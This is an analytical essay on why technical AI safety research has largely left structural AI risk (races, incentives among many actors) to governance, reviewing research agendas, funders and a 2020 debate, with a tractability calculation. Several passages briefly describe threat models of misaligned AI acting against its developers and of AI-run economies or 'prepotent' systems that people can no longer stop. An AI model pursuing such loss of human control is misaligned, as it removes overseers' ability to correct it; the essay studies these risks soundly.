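# Tractability and division of labor as explanations for the technical neglect of structural AI risk

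## Structural risk and the case for leaving it to others

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that changing one actor or one AI system would not have prevented. For example, a firm may skimp on testing because its competitors do, or an army may hand decisions to machines because it expects its enemy to. Technical AI safety is the research that uses mathematics, computer science and machine learning to make AI systems safe, and most of it has dealt with other problems. One defense of that choice is that machine learning is of little use for dealing with markets and politics. On this view, structural risk belongs to AI governance, which includes the norms, laws, politics and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, as well as the study of them. This defense is also an explanation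 of why technical researchers have done so little about structural risk, so evidence can count for or against it.

### The idea and its two directions

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into two kinds. Misuse risk is harm from someone using AI maliciously, for instance by forging a video to disrupt politics. Accident risk is harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies aimed at a single agent, such as taking the tool away from the malicious user or making the engineer more careful. In many situations, they argued, the level of risk would stay about the same even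 if that agent behaved differently. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

AI and structure affect each other. A technology can change the incentives that people face, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the railways of 1914. Because train schedules interlocked, a European state had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn largely defensive decisions, made under uncertainty, into a general war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, went further and called the war "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim less than Taylor and note that historians still argue about the railways' role. Their point depends only on the trains having run as designed,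 without anyone misusing them.

The main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. By improving data collection and processing, AI might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. A state that fears losing its forces then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

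Existing incentives also shape what people do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the engineers, who had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

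The official investigation gives a more mixed picture. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, which is an accident in the ordinary technical sense. But the board named the safety operator, who was looking at her phone in the driver's seat, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking, and Volvo found that with it active the crash did not happen in 17 of 20 simulations, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The operator pleaded guilty to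 endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). A prosecutor had already cleared the company of criminal liability, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*.

As a single event, the crash fails the test for structural risk, because Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had watched the road. The structural reading fits better as a claim about rates, that the test program would have remained dangerous with a different operator under the same commercial pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording, about the *level* of risk, is consistent with this reading, but people who use the Uber case as a textbook example of structural harm tend not to distinguish the single crash from the rate.

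### Is the category sharp enough to use?

Later writers split accident risk further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, separates misalignment from mistakes. In misalignment, an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, while in a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. AI alignment, the part of technical AI safety that tries to make an AI system do what its developers or users intend, targets misalignment. Google DeepMind left structural risks out of the strategy's scope. These are harms from "multi-agent dynamics" that no change to one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper states that these areas overlap and do not cover everything.

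The overlap has been much debated. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) proposed treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, only how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would reduce it. They did acknowledge that some cases involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as when competent firms gradually hand control to AI systems to avoid falling behind.

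The machine learning researcher David Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most of the risk of AI destroying humanity is structural, much like climate change. He thought "accident" makes negligence sound like bad luck and "misuse" suggests a villain, when the likelier culprits are people willing to put everyone at some risk for a large gain to themselves. Rohin Shah replied that the words have the opposite connotations, since people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, while "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Another participant, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction between systems that do what their designers wanted and systems that do not, but gave an example that is neither accident nor misuse, in which two countries each tell an AI to win a war, both systems obey,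 and humanity dies in the crossfire.

Clarke came to think that the extra category mostly confuses people, and that it is enough to remember that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once. That seems right for explaining a particular disaster. The category is more useful for deciding who should work on what, because that depends on the remedy. Uber needed a better classifier and different incentives, and these are separate jobs that call for different people. But the category's boundary is vague. A race to deploy unsafe systems can count as an alignment problem or a structural one, so a writer can make structural risk look more or less neglected by moving the boundary.

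### One human and one machine, or many

A second vocabulary comes closer to the way technical researchers divide their own work. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, label each case by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems. In the single/single case, one person, or one institution united enough to act like a person, delegates a task to one AI system. In the multi/multi case, many people or institutions delegate to many systems. Building a tool that shows a developer how one model works is single/single research. Multi/multi research would include finding ways for rival companies' systems to interact without disaster. Shah and colleagues note that most harms from failures in the multi/multi case would be structural in their terms, though "multi/multi" is not a synonym for structural risk.

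Critch and Krueger observed that technical work on catastrophic risk had focused primarily on the single/single case, plausibly because getting a machine to do what even one human wants is still hard. They doubted that a powerful system would stay in that case for long. Outsiders would want a share of control, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and competitors would have reason to build their own systems.

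Critch and Krueger give two answers to whether anyone must prepare *technical* solutions for that world. The optimist expects people to coordinate by non-technical means once they have reliable single/single systems. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and engineers agreed on the internet's protocols without a formal hierarchy. The pessimist points to the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which resulted from interactions between competing traders' algorithms, and expects worse as algorithms gain a wider scope of action. Critch and Krueger do not predict who will be right, but think it wise to work on the technical problems in advance. The defense of neglect needs something close to the optimist's answer. Neither of the optimist's precedents is strong evidence for that answer, since technical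 people solved the coordination problem in the internet example.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Working on even a grave problem may be a poor use of one more person's time. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, sets out a common way to compare problems using three factors. Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is how much progress added effort would produce, which 80,000 Hours measures as the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives now.

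The factors combine into a simple rule if returns to effort are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort solves the same further share of the problem. Write I for importance, R for the effort already spent and p(R) for the share solved so far. One more unit of effort is worth I × p′(R), where p′ is the rate at which the share grows. Under logarithmic returns p(R) = a + T ln R, with a and T constant, so p′(R) = T/R and

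value of one more worker = I × T / R.

Here T stands for tractability, and doubling the effort solves T × ln 2, or about 0.69 T, of the problem. Suppose two problems are equally important and tractable, and 1,000 people have worked on one and 50 on the other for the same length of time. A newcomer does 20 times as much good on the second. The second problem would have to be 20 times less tractable to cancel that advantage.

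Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns by treating a field as many separate problems, with about as many at each order of magnitude of difficulty and no link between difficulty and benefit. If people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold rise in difficulty takes ten times the effort and yields about the same benefit. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) reports that data on drug approvals and past research progress support the pattern. But the approximation can fail near the beginning and the end of a field, and technical work on structural risk is near its beginning.

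Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, weakens the defense by arguing that most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of effort has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same chance, and Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved after one doubling. A claim that one problem is hopeless compared with another therefore needs special support. Kwa says this could come from showing that returns depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, that the problem is impossible in principle, or that nobody has a plan of attack, as with teleportation. A reply to Kwa adds that extreme neglect can itself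 be a warning, because a field with no organizations has nowhere to put new money.

The rule also wrongly treats workers as interchangeable. 80,000 Hours therefore adds personal fit as a factor, and estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons.

### The defense and its four claims

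With these pieces, a technical researcher can make a strong case for leaving structural risk to others, even while granting that the risk is enormous. The remedy is to change the incentives of many actors at once, which societies usually do through legislatures, regulators and courts, or between states through treaties. A better training method doesn't change those incentives. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked who was missing from AI policy, they named social scientists and historians. A machine learning researcher who switched would enter that work as a beginner and abandon alignment problems that few other people can solve. This is an argument from comparative advantage, which says that people should do the work that requires them to give up the least. In the rule above, T is low for this researcher, and R must include everything that governance researchers and officials already do. A problem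 can therefore look neglected from inside a machine learning laboratory and still have enough people working on it elsewhere.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe are only partly on the side of this argument. They also wrote that social scientists would have to collaborate closely with technical experts, and that international norms need technical means of monitoring. The defense has to show that such contributions are small, or that someone is making them. It comes apart into four claims:

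1. Technical skill gives little purchase on structural risk. Serious technical attempts that got nowhere would support this, and tools or experiments that improved the outcome of markets, bargaining or races would count against it, though a lack of results proves little if tractability itself depends on who has already worked on a problem.

2. Researchers and funders divided the work deliberately. Agendas and grant decisions that assigned structural risk to governance, with reasons given at the time, would support this, and silence or reasons supplied afterwards would weaken it.

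3. AI governance took up its share. Research, staff and laws directed at incentives among many actors would support this, and a governance field occupied mainly with misuse and accidents would count against it.

4. Nothing was left over. The claim holds if every serious structural risk has an owner, meaning an actor with the duty, the means and the staff to reduce it, and a single serious risk without one is enough to refute it.

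The claims can fail separately. If technical skill is of little use but governance researchers never took up the work, technical researchers chose reasonably and the risk is still neglected. A division of labor that nobody planned might also work well, and then the defense would justify what technical researchers did without explaining why they did it.

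## What research agendas and funders said about dividing the work

The claim that the work was divided deliberately is the easiest of the four to check, because researchers and funders wrote down their intentions. The division could have arisen in three ways. One is planned assignment, where someone gives structural risk to a group that is able and willing to take it. Another is separate choices, where each researcher or organization has a reason to work on something else but makes no arrangement for the rest. The third is drift, where people work on whatever their training suggests and nobody asks who is covering structural risk.

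Agendas and grant announcements help distinguish the tractability explanation from the division-of-labor one, but they are weak evidence of motive. People usually write an agenda after they have started the work, when they have an incentive to call the problems they chose tractable. Praise for a neighboring field is also weak evidence, because it is easy to give. The best evidence comes from writers who name a problem they are leaving out, give a reason, and say who will work on it instead, but few did all three.

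### The agendas of 2013 to 2016

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. More than 8,000 people signed it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described the research that the signatories were endorsing in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Their short-term list starts with economics, followed by law and ethics, and then computer science. Several of the questions are structural, including whether autonomous weapons would make governments less averse to conflict or start accidental wars, and whether automation will concentrate income further. They wrote that the legal and ethical questions would need computer scientists, lawyers, political scientists and ethicists.

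The long-term list, for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, has only four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't still misbehave), security against attack, and human control. Economics and law are no longer included. The closest thing to a problem with many actors is a line about how an AI system should allow for correlations between its own behavior and that of other agents. Russell and colleagues gave no reason for the change, which looks unplanned. They presented the long-term topics as additions to the short-term ones, so they may have assumed that the social research would continue. But they didn't say who should study arms races between developers of superhuman systems.

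The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit devoted to the risks of smarter-than-human AI, had chosen more deliberately. MIRI (2013) explained why it would spend only a minority of its budget on "strategic research", meaning work on how AI will develop and which interventions would help. It argued that such research was hard to buy because very few people could do it well, and that MIRI had a comparative advantage in the mathematics of "Friendly AI", a self-improving AI that reliably keeps humane values. It also argued that mathematics won academic attention more easily, because a mathematician can take up a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's assumptions about the future. As an example, it cited a draft result that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on within hours.

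These are recognizably the arguments of the defense, and MIRI made them six years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structural risk, so the defense was not invented afterwards as an excuse. But if hardly anyone can do strategic research, as MIRI argued, then it is also badly neglected, and training more people may be very valuable. MIRI still rated good strategic research highly, and planned for one staff member to spend nearly all of 2013 on it.

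A year later, in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI proposed to leave most strategic research to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute "if they hire researchers". This is the closest any of the early documents comes to a planned assignment of the work, although the condition shows that two of the three organizations weren't yet ready to take it on. MIRI also called its own technical agenda "highly tractable", arguing that a year of work had brought progress on many fronts and that more researchers could make more. The plan contains no comparable estimate for strategic research.

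The reasons differed even inside MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant explains moving from strategy to technical work. Part of the reason was that no one else would start making technical progress, but the larger part included expecting that certain strategic insights would come only from doing Friendly AI research. On this view, technical work was a way to learn about strategy, which makes it hard to separate the two cleanly.

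In the technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (December 2014), Soares and Fallenstein limited themselves to problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to making AI safe, and unsafe to leave to later AI systems. By tractable they meant concrete and open to immediate progress. In a proper division of labor, they left out program verification, which they called crucial, because a vibrant community was already studying it. They did not say the same of races or institutions, which their explanation of why they chose these problems never mentions. The three challenges they started from all concern one agent and its programmers: making it pursue its goals reliably, specifying good goals, and getting it to cooperate when its programmers correct it. Critch and Krueger later pointed out that the agenda doesn't directly address AI systems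 that serve several stakeholders.

MIRI's chosen successors received funding. In the first half of 2015, the Future of Life Institute asked for proposals under a program that Elon Musk funded. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the call invited research projects by small teams or individuals and, separately, new centers for policy and forecasting. The round awarded nearly $7 million, and its largest grant went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge center for AI strategy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the grant as $1.5 million, a little over a fifth of the round, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as lead investigator. Under the proposal, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) quoted,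 the center would study the strategic implications of AI systems that exceed human abilities, and the best policy responses.

So a small circle of organizations planned the division, and a funder paid for the other half of the work. However, the plan did not keep technical and non-technical researchers apart, since the new center was to employ computer scientists and mathematicians alongside philosophers and policy analysts. Its remit was also much wider than structural risk, and the announcements did not commit it to studying incentives among competing developers in particular. An understanding among four or five institutions also can't explain what machine learning researchers elsewhere decided to do.

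*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, lists research problems that concern only accidents. It sorts them by where in the design of a system something goes wrong, using a robot that cleans an office as its running example. A designer may choose an objective that ignores side effects, or one that the system can satisfy by cheating. Checking the system's behavior may take too many resources to do often. The system may do damage while it explores, or fail when conditions differ from its training. Amodei and colleagues chose these problems because they were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the day.

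*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) briefly endorses work outside its own topics. It uses the phrase "strongly support" for work on economics and policy, and near the end it lists policy as a related problem, asking how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. It predicts useful overlap with its own topics. But it gives no reason to think that machine learning researchers would do badly at such questions, and it doesn't assign them to anyone else. It gives a good reason for the topics it includes but none for those it leaves out. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) repeats the phrase of strong support, this time for policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, and by then the phrase seems to be a convention of such papers.

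One passage in *Concrete Problems* shows how easily a structural question can become a technical one. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. Economists usually attribute these harms to bad incentives and try to correct them with taxes, property rights or rules. The paper instead proposes building a machine that understands the interests of everyone around it and avoids harming them. Both approaches might help, but only the second belongs on a list of machine learning problems.

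### How the line hardened

Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of AI safety and is now called Coefficient Giving, did not divide the work sharply at first. Its 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists technical research alongside research in law, ethics, economics and policy as things a philanthropist could fund. In a 2016 post with the same main title, Karnofsky rated the whole field together as high in importance, high in neglectedness and reasonable in tractability. The foundation's general page on the subject then separated the work by purpose, with technical research meant to reduce the risk of accidents and strategic and policy work meant to make society better prepared. Daniel Dewey, who had helped write *Research Priorities*, was the foundation's program officer for AI by 2017. That year, his *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* also separated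 the risks, distinguishing misalignment risks from strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors react to advanced AI.

The foundation eventually had separate grant portfolios for alignment and governance. Its staff later wrote that the distinction had been less clear in 2015. None of these documents contains an argument that technical people can't help with structural risk. The foundation seems to have sorted its grants by type of work, as a growing organization would, and having separate portfolios then made the division last longer than the original reasons for it. For example, a proposal to study bargaining between AI systems doesn't fit neatly into either portfolio.

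By 2025 the division between technical and governance work had shifted again. Open Philanthropy was inviting governance proposals in six areas. The first listed was technical AI governance, technical work meant to inform or enforce governance, such as measuring what a model can do or verifying compliance with an agreement. Open Philanthropy evidently saw some use for technical skill in governance.

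Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and co-author of *Concrete Problems*, gave the best-known description of the division in *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020). He presented a tree with "make AI go well" at the top and separate branches below for making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its impacts. Governance belongs roughly in the last branch. Christiano placed his own work in the alignment branch, and later that year he, Critch and Shah disagreed about how much technical effort the other branches deserved.

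Christiano's tree doesn't neatly separate technical problems from structural ones. Its alignment branch includes the "alignment tax", the extra cost of insisting on an AI system that is aligned. Developers can pay this tax, or researchers can reduce it. Paying it is a structural problem, because whether developers will pay depends heavily on competition, and a company that pays may lose to one that doesn't. Reducing it is a technical problem, but doing so also weakens the incentive to cut corners. If an aligned system cost no more than an unaligned one, racing developers would have little reason to choose the unaligned one. The tree therefore contains a counterexample to the idea that machine learning cannot affect incentives, though it applies only to incentives that come from the cost of safety, and not to those that would keep two armies racing even if alignment were cheaper.

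### Google DeepMind's two reasons

Among leading AI companies, Google DeepMind stated the defense most clearly, in its strategy of April 2025. Shah and colleagues wanted to prevent severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. They sorted the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks according to the kind of remedy that would work. The user is the adversary in misuse and the AI system is the adversary in misalignment, while mistakes and structural risks have no adversary.

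The strategy covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues left out mistakes because they thought severe harm from them much less likely, and because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, should reduce it further. They called structural risks serious, but excluded them because each often needs a "bespoke approach", and because an AI developer is badly placed to create the new norms or institutions that are often required. Their examples include AI companions that displace real relationships, a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, surveillance that makes dictatorships permanent, and weapons that upset the balance between attack and defense. Elsewhere they add that people may first have to settle politically what would count as a solution, and that a single technical solution to all or most of the problems is unlikely.

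Google DeepMind chose to exclude structural risk, and the reasons it gave concern tractability rather than importance. The group had considered the subject, since Allan Dafoe, who introduced the concept with Zwetsloot, is one of the paper's 30 authors. His authorship doesn't mean that he would have drawn the boundary there himself.

Structural risks differ from misuse in needing bespoke approaches, but only up to a point, because misuse also demands a great deal of separate work on each danger. To decide whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, someone has to settle which weapons count and how much help is too much, and Shah and colleagues expect this to take "an enormous amount of threat modeling". After that, though, the same defenses work against both biological weapons and hacking: training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting access and protecting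 it from theft. For structural risks, it is hard to think of one defense that would both protect lonely users and prevent permanent dictatorships.

Still, much of that variety comes from how Shah and colleagues define structural risk, which covers any harm that nobody intends and that builds up slowly. The same tools might well apply across a narrower problem, such as developers racing each other. Shah and colleagues don't expect a single technical solution for misalignment either. They combine better oversight, training, monitoring and security, so that one defense can catch what another misses. The lack of a general remedy for structural risk is therefore weak evidence about whether technical work could help with a particular one.

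The point about developers is stronger, but it is about companies. By definition, one developer can't remove a structural risk by changing its own behavior, and a company has no authority to write laws for its competitors. Machine learning researchers at universities or government institutes don't have the same limits. The argument is therefore a much weaker reason for the technical field as a whole to spend its effort elsewhere than it is for Google DeepMind. It is incomplete even for a company, because a company can try to change other developers' incentives. Shah and colleagues made a modest attempt to do this with their paper, which they hoped would help build consensus on safety standards and so prevent a race to the bottom.

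They also admit that the parts of the strategy they kept depend on the part they left out. If one developer blocks dangerous uses and another doesn't, a criminal can switch to the less secure system. If an incautious developer races ahead, the others' restraint may achieve very little. They call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

The strategy describes structural risks as developing slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. But it also assumes that very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that AI research done by AI might then speed up until people have very little time to notice problems and react. If that happened, institutions that normally take years to adapt would have much less time to do so.

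Shah and colleagues claim that their technical work helps indirectly. If developers can align a model to any target they choose, a regulator can require behavior that is hard to define exactly, and developers can train for it. This seems right, and it contributes to governance. But it helps only after someone has chosen a good target and made every developer adopt it, and those two steps are most of the structural problem. A government could also use the same technique to make its AI systems loyal to the ruling party.

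Finally, Google DeepMind leaves approaches to structural risk "for future work" without saying who will do that work. Its exclusion of structural risk is therefore a separate choice, for which it gives reasons, and less of a planned division of labor than MIRI's was in 2014.

Other organizations have drawn the boundary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, came from asking members of its alignment team which open problems mattered. Nearly all the answers concern a single model: measuring its abilities and alignment, understanding its reasoning, monitoring it, supervising it and protecting it from attack. But the final group, headed "Miscellaneous," includes governance for many interacting AI agents. Anthropic warns that a group of agents may fail through poor coordination, as human societies do, even if every agent is aligned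 with human values. It suggests restricting what agents may do in a given context, rewarding cooperative behavior, and perhaps learning such rules from observation, with help from game theory.

Technical researchers at a leading company thought this structural risk was suitable for technical work, which counts against the claim that structural risks are neglected because they are all intractable. But the proposal covers only a small part of the subject, since it deals with agents whose rules somebody can set and not with rival companies or states that accept no common rules. Anthropic stressed that the list was neither comprehensive nor a plan of its own work, so the proposal's place under "Miscellaneous" is weak evidence about priorities.

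MIRI, the organization that had argued most explicitly for specializing in mathematics, turned back toward policy and public outreach in 2024. A reader who welcomed the change wrote in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that technical alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time and that the alternative was to slow AI down. But the reader wondered whether MIRI's staff could make the switch, since they may have been hired for their technical knowledge and policy might need quite different skills.

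### What each field leaves to the others

A deliberate division of labor can still be a mistake. In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022), Kulveit and colleagues at Charles University in Prague argued that researchers divide AI risk along boundaries between systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, or a developer and a government. Each line of work focuses on one boundary and sets the others aside. Typically, researchers try to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and assume that the AI will then handle politics. Governance researchers similarly focus on part of the problem. This is harmless if the problems are only weakly connected, but Kulveit and colleagues expect strong connections. For example, a narrow AI system that obeys its owner perfectly and is very good at persuasion would be a success for alignment but could disrupt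 politics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, objected that getting an AI to do what its developers want is vastly harder and more lethal than any of the other problems. He added that the skills it requires are mostly unrelated to those needed to stop an employee from selling code or to win over a government. He suspected that people were moving to questions of human cooperation because those *looked* easier. The usual defense of researchers who avoid politics is the opposite, that politics looks harder.

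Kulveit answered that the disagreement came from different pictures of the future. He thought Yudkowsky imagined a sudden jump, after which one system decides everything and politics no longer matters. Kulveit expected gradual progress in which no single system can overpower the rest of the world. Politics would then change long before the most dangerous systems arrived, and AI would do some of the coordinating, so the technical details of AI systems would affect how well societies cooperate. Another participant, who shared Yudkowsky's reaction, doubted that gradual progress was the real point of disagreement.

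They could both be right about what they know best. Connected problems can still require separate skills. An engineer can build a device for verifying a treaty without training in diplomacy, but does need to know what the treaty will require. Specialization is fine in such cases as long as someone carries information between the specialists. Kulveit's criticism is strongest where nobody does, and the early agendas endorsed policy work without naming a partner in it or providing for that exchange of information.

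Yudkowsky's position was not a planned division of labor either. He did not object to people working on governance, but he expected them to fail without a technical solution that nobody had. This explains why he worked on alignment himself, but it does not show that anyone else was dealing with structural risk.

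## The 2020 dispute over where technical skill does most good

In autumn 2020, three researchers argued publicly about whether someone with computer science skills should work on alignment or on structural risk. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's strategy, defended alignment by comparing the two on importance, neglectedness and tractability, which none of the early agendas had done. Andrew Critch, who had published ARCHES with David Krueger a few months earlier, thought alignment was getting too much of the attention. Paul Christiano agreed with Critch that institutions matter greatly but doubted that computer scientists were the right people to improve them.

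### Shah's comparison

Shah was responding to an essay by Allan Dafoe on how AI governance research can have an impact, and to an interview with Critch about ARCHES. Dafoe and Critch both expected a world with many specialized AI systems, which brings dangers besides misalignment. Shah asked what a person with technical skills should do about those dangers.

On importance, he had earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) from failed alignment at about 10%, assuming nobody concerned with the long-term future worked to prevent it. He had heard estimates from under 1% to 80%, though these usually didn't make the same assumption. Structural risk was harder to estimate, but he was inclined to give it a similar probability. He didn't accept Critch's view that it was far larger, because regulators and national security agencies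 would already be trying to prevent such disasters.

Shah judged neglectedness by the amount of effort coming from effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He thought they put perhaps 10 to 100 times as much effort into alignment as into governance and multi/multi problems, and that the gap was even wider among people with technical skills.

Shah thought tractability favored alignment. Dafoe had argued that so much about structural risk is uncertain that the field needs to build expertise in computer science, social science and policymaking. Shah inferred that solving the whole problem would take a lot of work. Alignment seemed to him a single technical problem with much less uncertainty, so he expected a unit of work to achieve more there.

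He also expected technical ideas to make up a smaller part of any solution to structural risk, since societies seemed to have handled such problems through governance and regulation, without much technical research. If anything, he thought this made structural risk more tractable, because turning someone into a respected expert looked easier than solving a hard technical problem that was not yet clearly defined. People who defend the neglect of structural risk often miss that a problem can be tractable even if technical research contributes little to solving it. For example, a programmer who retrains as a specialist in nuclear command systems might reduce the risk of war without writing any algorithms.

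The same remark weakens Shah's case for alignment. He had just called alignment more tractable because it was less uncertain, but here he called its contours uncertain too. The two views are consistent if structural risk is even more uncertain, but the size of the difference in tractability is then unclear. Shah ended up "pretty uncertain" which of the two he would recommend to a technical person equally suited to both. He leaned toward governance for generalists, and Critch agreed.

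### How much more tractable alignment would have to be

Shah put no number on tractability, but his other figures imply one. The calculation here is the author's own, not Shah's. It applies the earlier rule that one more worker is worth importance times tractability divided by effort already spent, or I × T / R. Writing a for alignment and s for structural risk, alignment is the better choice if

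Tₐ / Tₛ > (Iₛ / Iₐ) × (Rₐ / Rₛ).

If structural risk and alignment are equally important, the first ratio on the right is 1. Shah's estimate of neglect makes the second 10 to 100, so alignment would have to be more than 10 to 100 times as tractable. Kwa expected the tractability of most solvable problems to differ by a factor of at most about 100. If structural risk were three times as important as alignment, alignment would have to be more than 30 to 300 times as tractable. If structural risk were a third as important, the range would be about 3 to 33.

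This assumes logarithmic returns, a worker who is equally good at both jobs, and that only the effort of effective altruists counts. The last assumption matters most. Shah allowed for outsiders' work by lowering his estimate of the risk that remained, but that work belongs in R as well. Suppose 100 effective altruists work on alignment and 5 on structural risk, so alignment must be 20 times as tractable. If officials and academics do as much work on structural risk as another 45 people, and none on alignment, the required advantage falls to 2. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much ordinary government work reduces structural risk from AI.

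Personal fit can matter as much. Being ten times as productive in alignment as in structural work cancels a tenfold difference in neglect. The rule is also least reliable for a field this small, whose first members may spend years developing methods before they achieve anything. Shah's point about building expertise is strongest here. Even so, a defender of alignment who accepts his estimates of importance and neglect needs to show a large advantage in tractability or fit, and it isn't enough that alignment is somewhat better defined.

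### Harms that are nobody's job

In an interview that the Future of Life Institute published in September 2020, Critch said he expected companies to solve much of the single/single problem, because they need AI systems that do what customers want and keep working in unfamiliar conditions. He thought the most likely source of existential risk was harm to outsiders from competition among many AI systems and their owners, which companies have no such commercial incentive to prevent.

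When a harm comes from many interacting parties, no single party is to blame, and no one is responsible for preventing it. Critch gives the example of a patient who gets a huge medical bill because an authorization form was missing. The patient could have checked, and the doctor's office could have sent the form or warned the patient. Each can reasonably blame the other, so the problem persists. Critch concluded that such problems would stay neglected, which makes work on them more valuable.

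Critch and Krueger had described how this could happen with AI. In one scenario, a group releases a powerful system that lacks some crucial ability, and the system acquires it from an algorithm that another group publishes independently. The result is what they call prepotent AI, which changes the world at least as much as humanity has and which people can no longer stop. Neither group built it alone, and each may have had good commercial reasons to continue, much as countries do when they keep emitting carbon. In another scenario, companies run entirely by AI take over mining, manufacturing and finance until they can trade among themselves without people. No one makes this economy safe because no one ever decided to deploy it. Humans then have no economic leverage over the companies, whose pollution alone might make the Earth uninhabitable.

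Critch and Krueger also explain how progress on alignment could backfire. They distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A breakthrough in single/single alignment helps later research on the multi/multi case, but it can cause harm if companies use it to release many systems for many customers before anyone understands how those systems will interact. Rivals may also be more willing to race if they trust their own systems more. If they are right, the order in which problems get solved matters, and perfecting the technical half of the work could make the other half harder.

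Critch and Krueger still considered alignment important. They called it the first and simplest prerequisite for the rest, and stated that they were not arguing for any ranking of their research directions. Krueger also doubted Critch's premise that economic incentives would solve single/single alignment well enough, or soon enough. The "nobody's job" argument doesn't depend on that premise, since a harm can have no one responsible for it whether or not companies solve alignment. But the premise does make moving people out of alignment seem to do little harm.

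### Governance demands and Critch's scores

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November, Critch (2020) ranked areas of research. He proposed that technical work could reduce existential risk mainly by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society, such as the demand that AI be fair or not cause human extinction.

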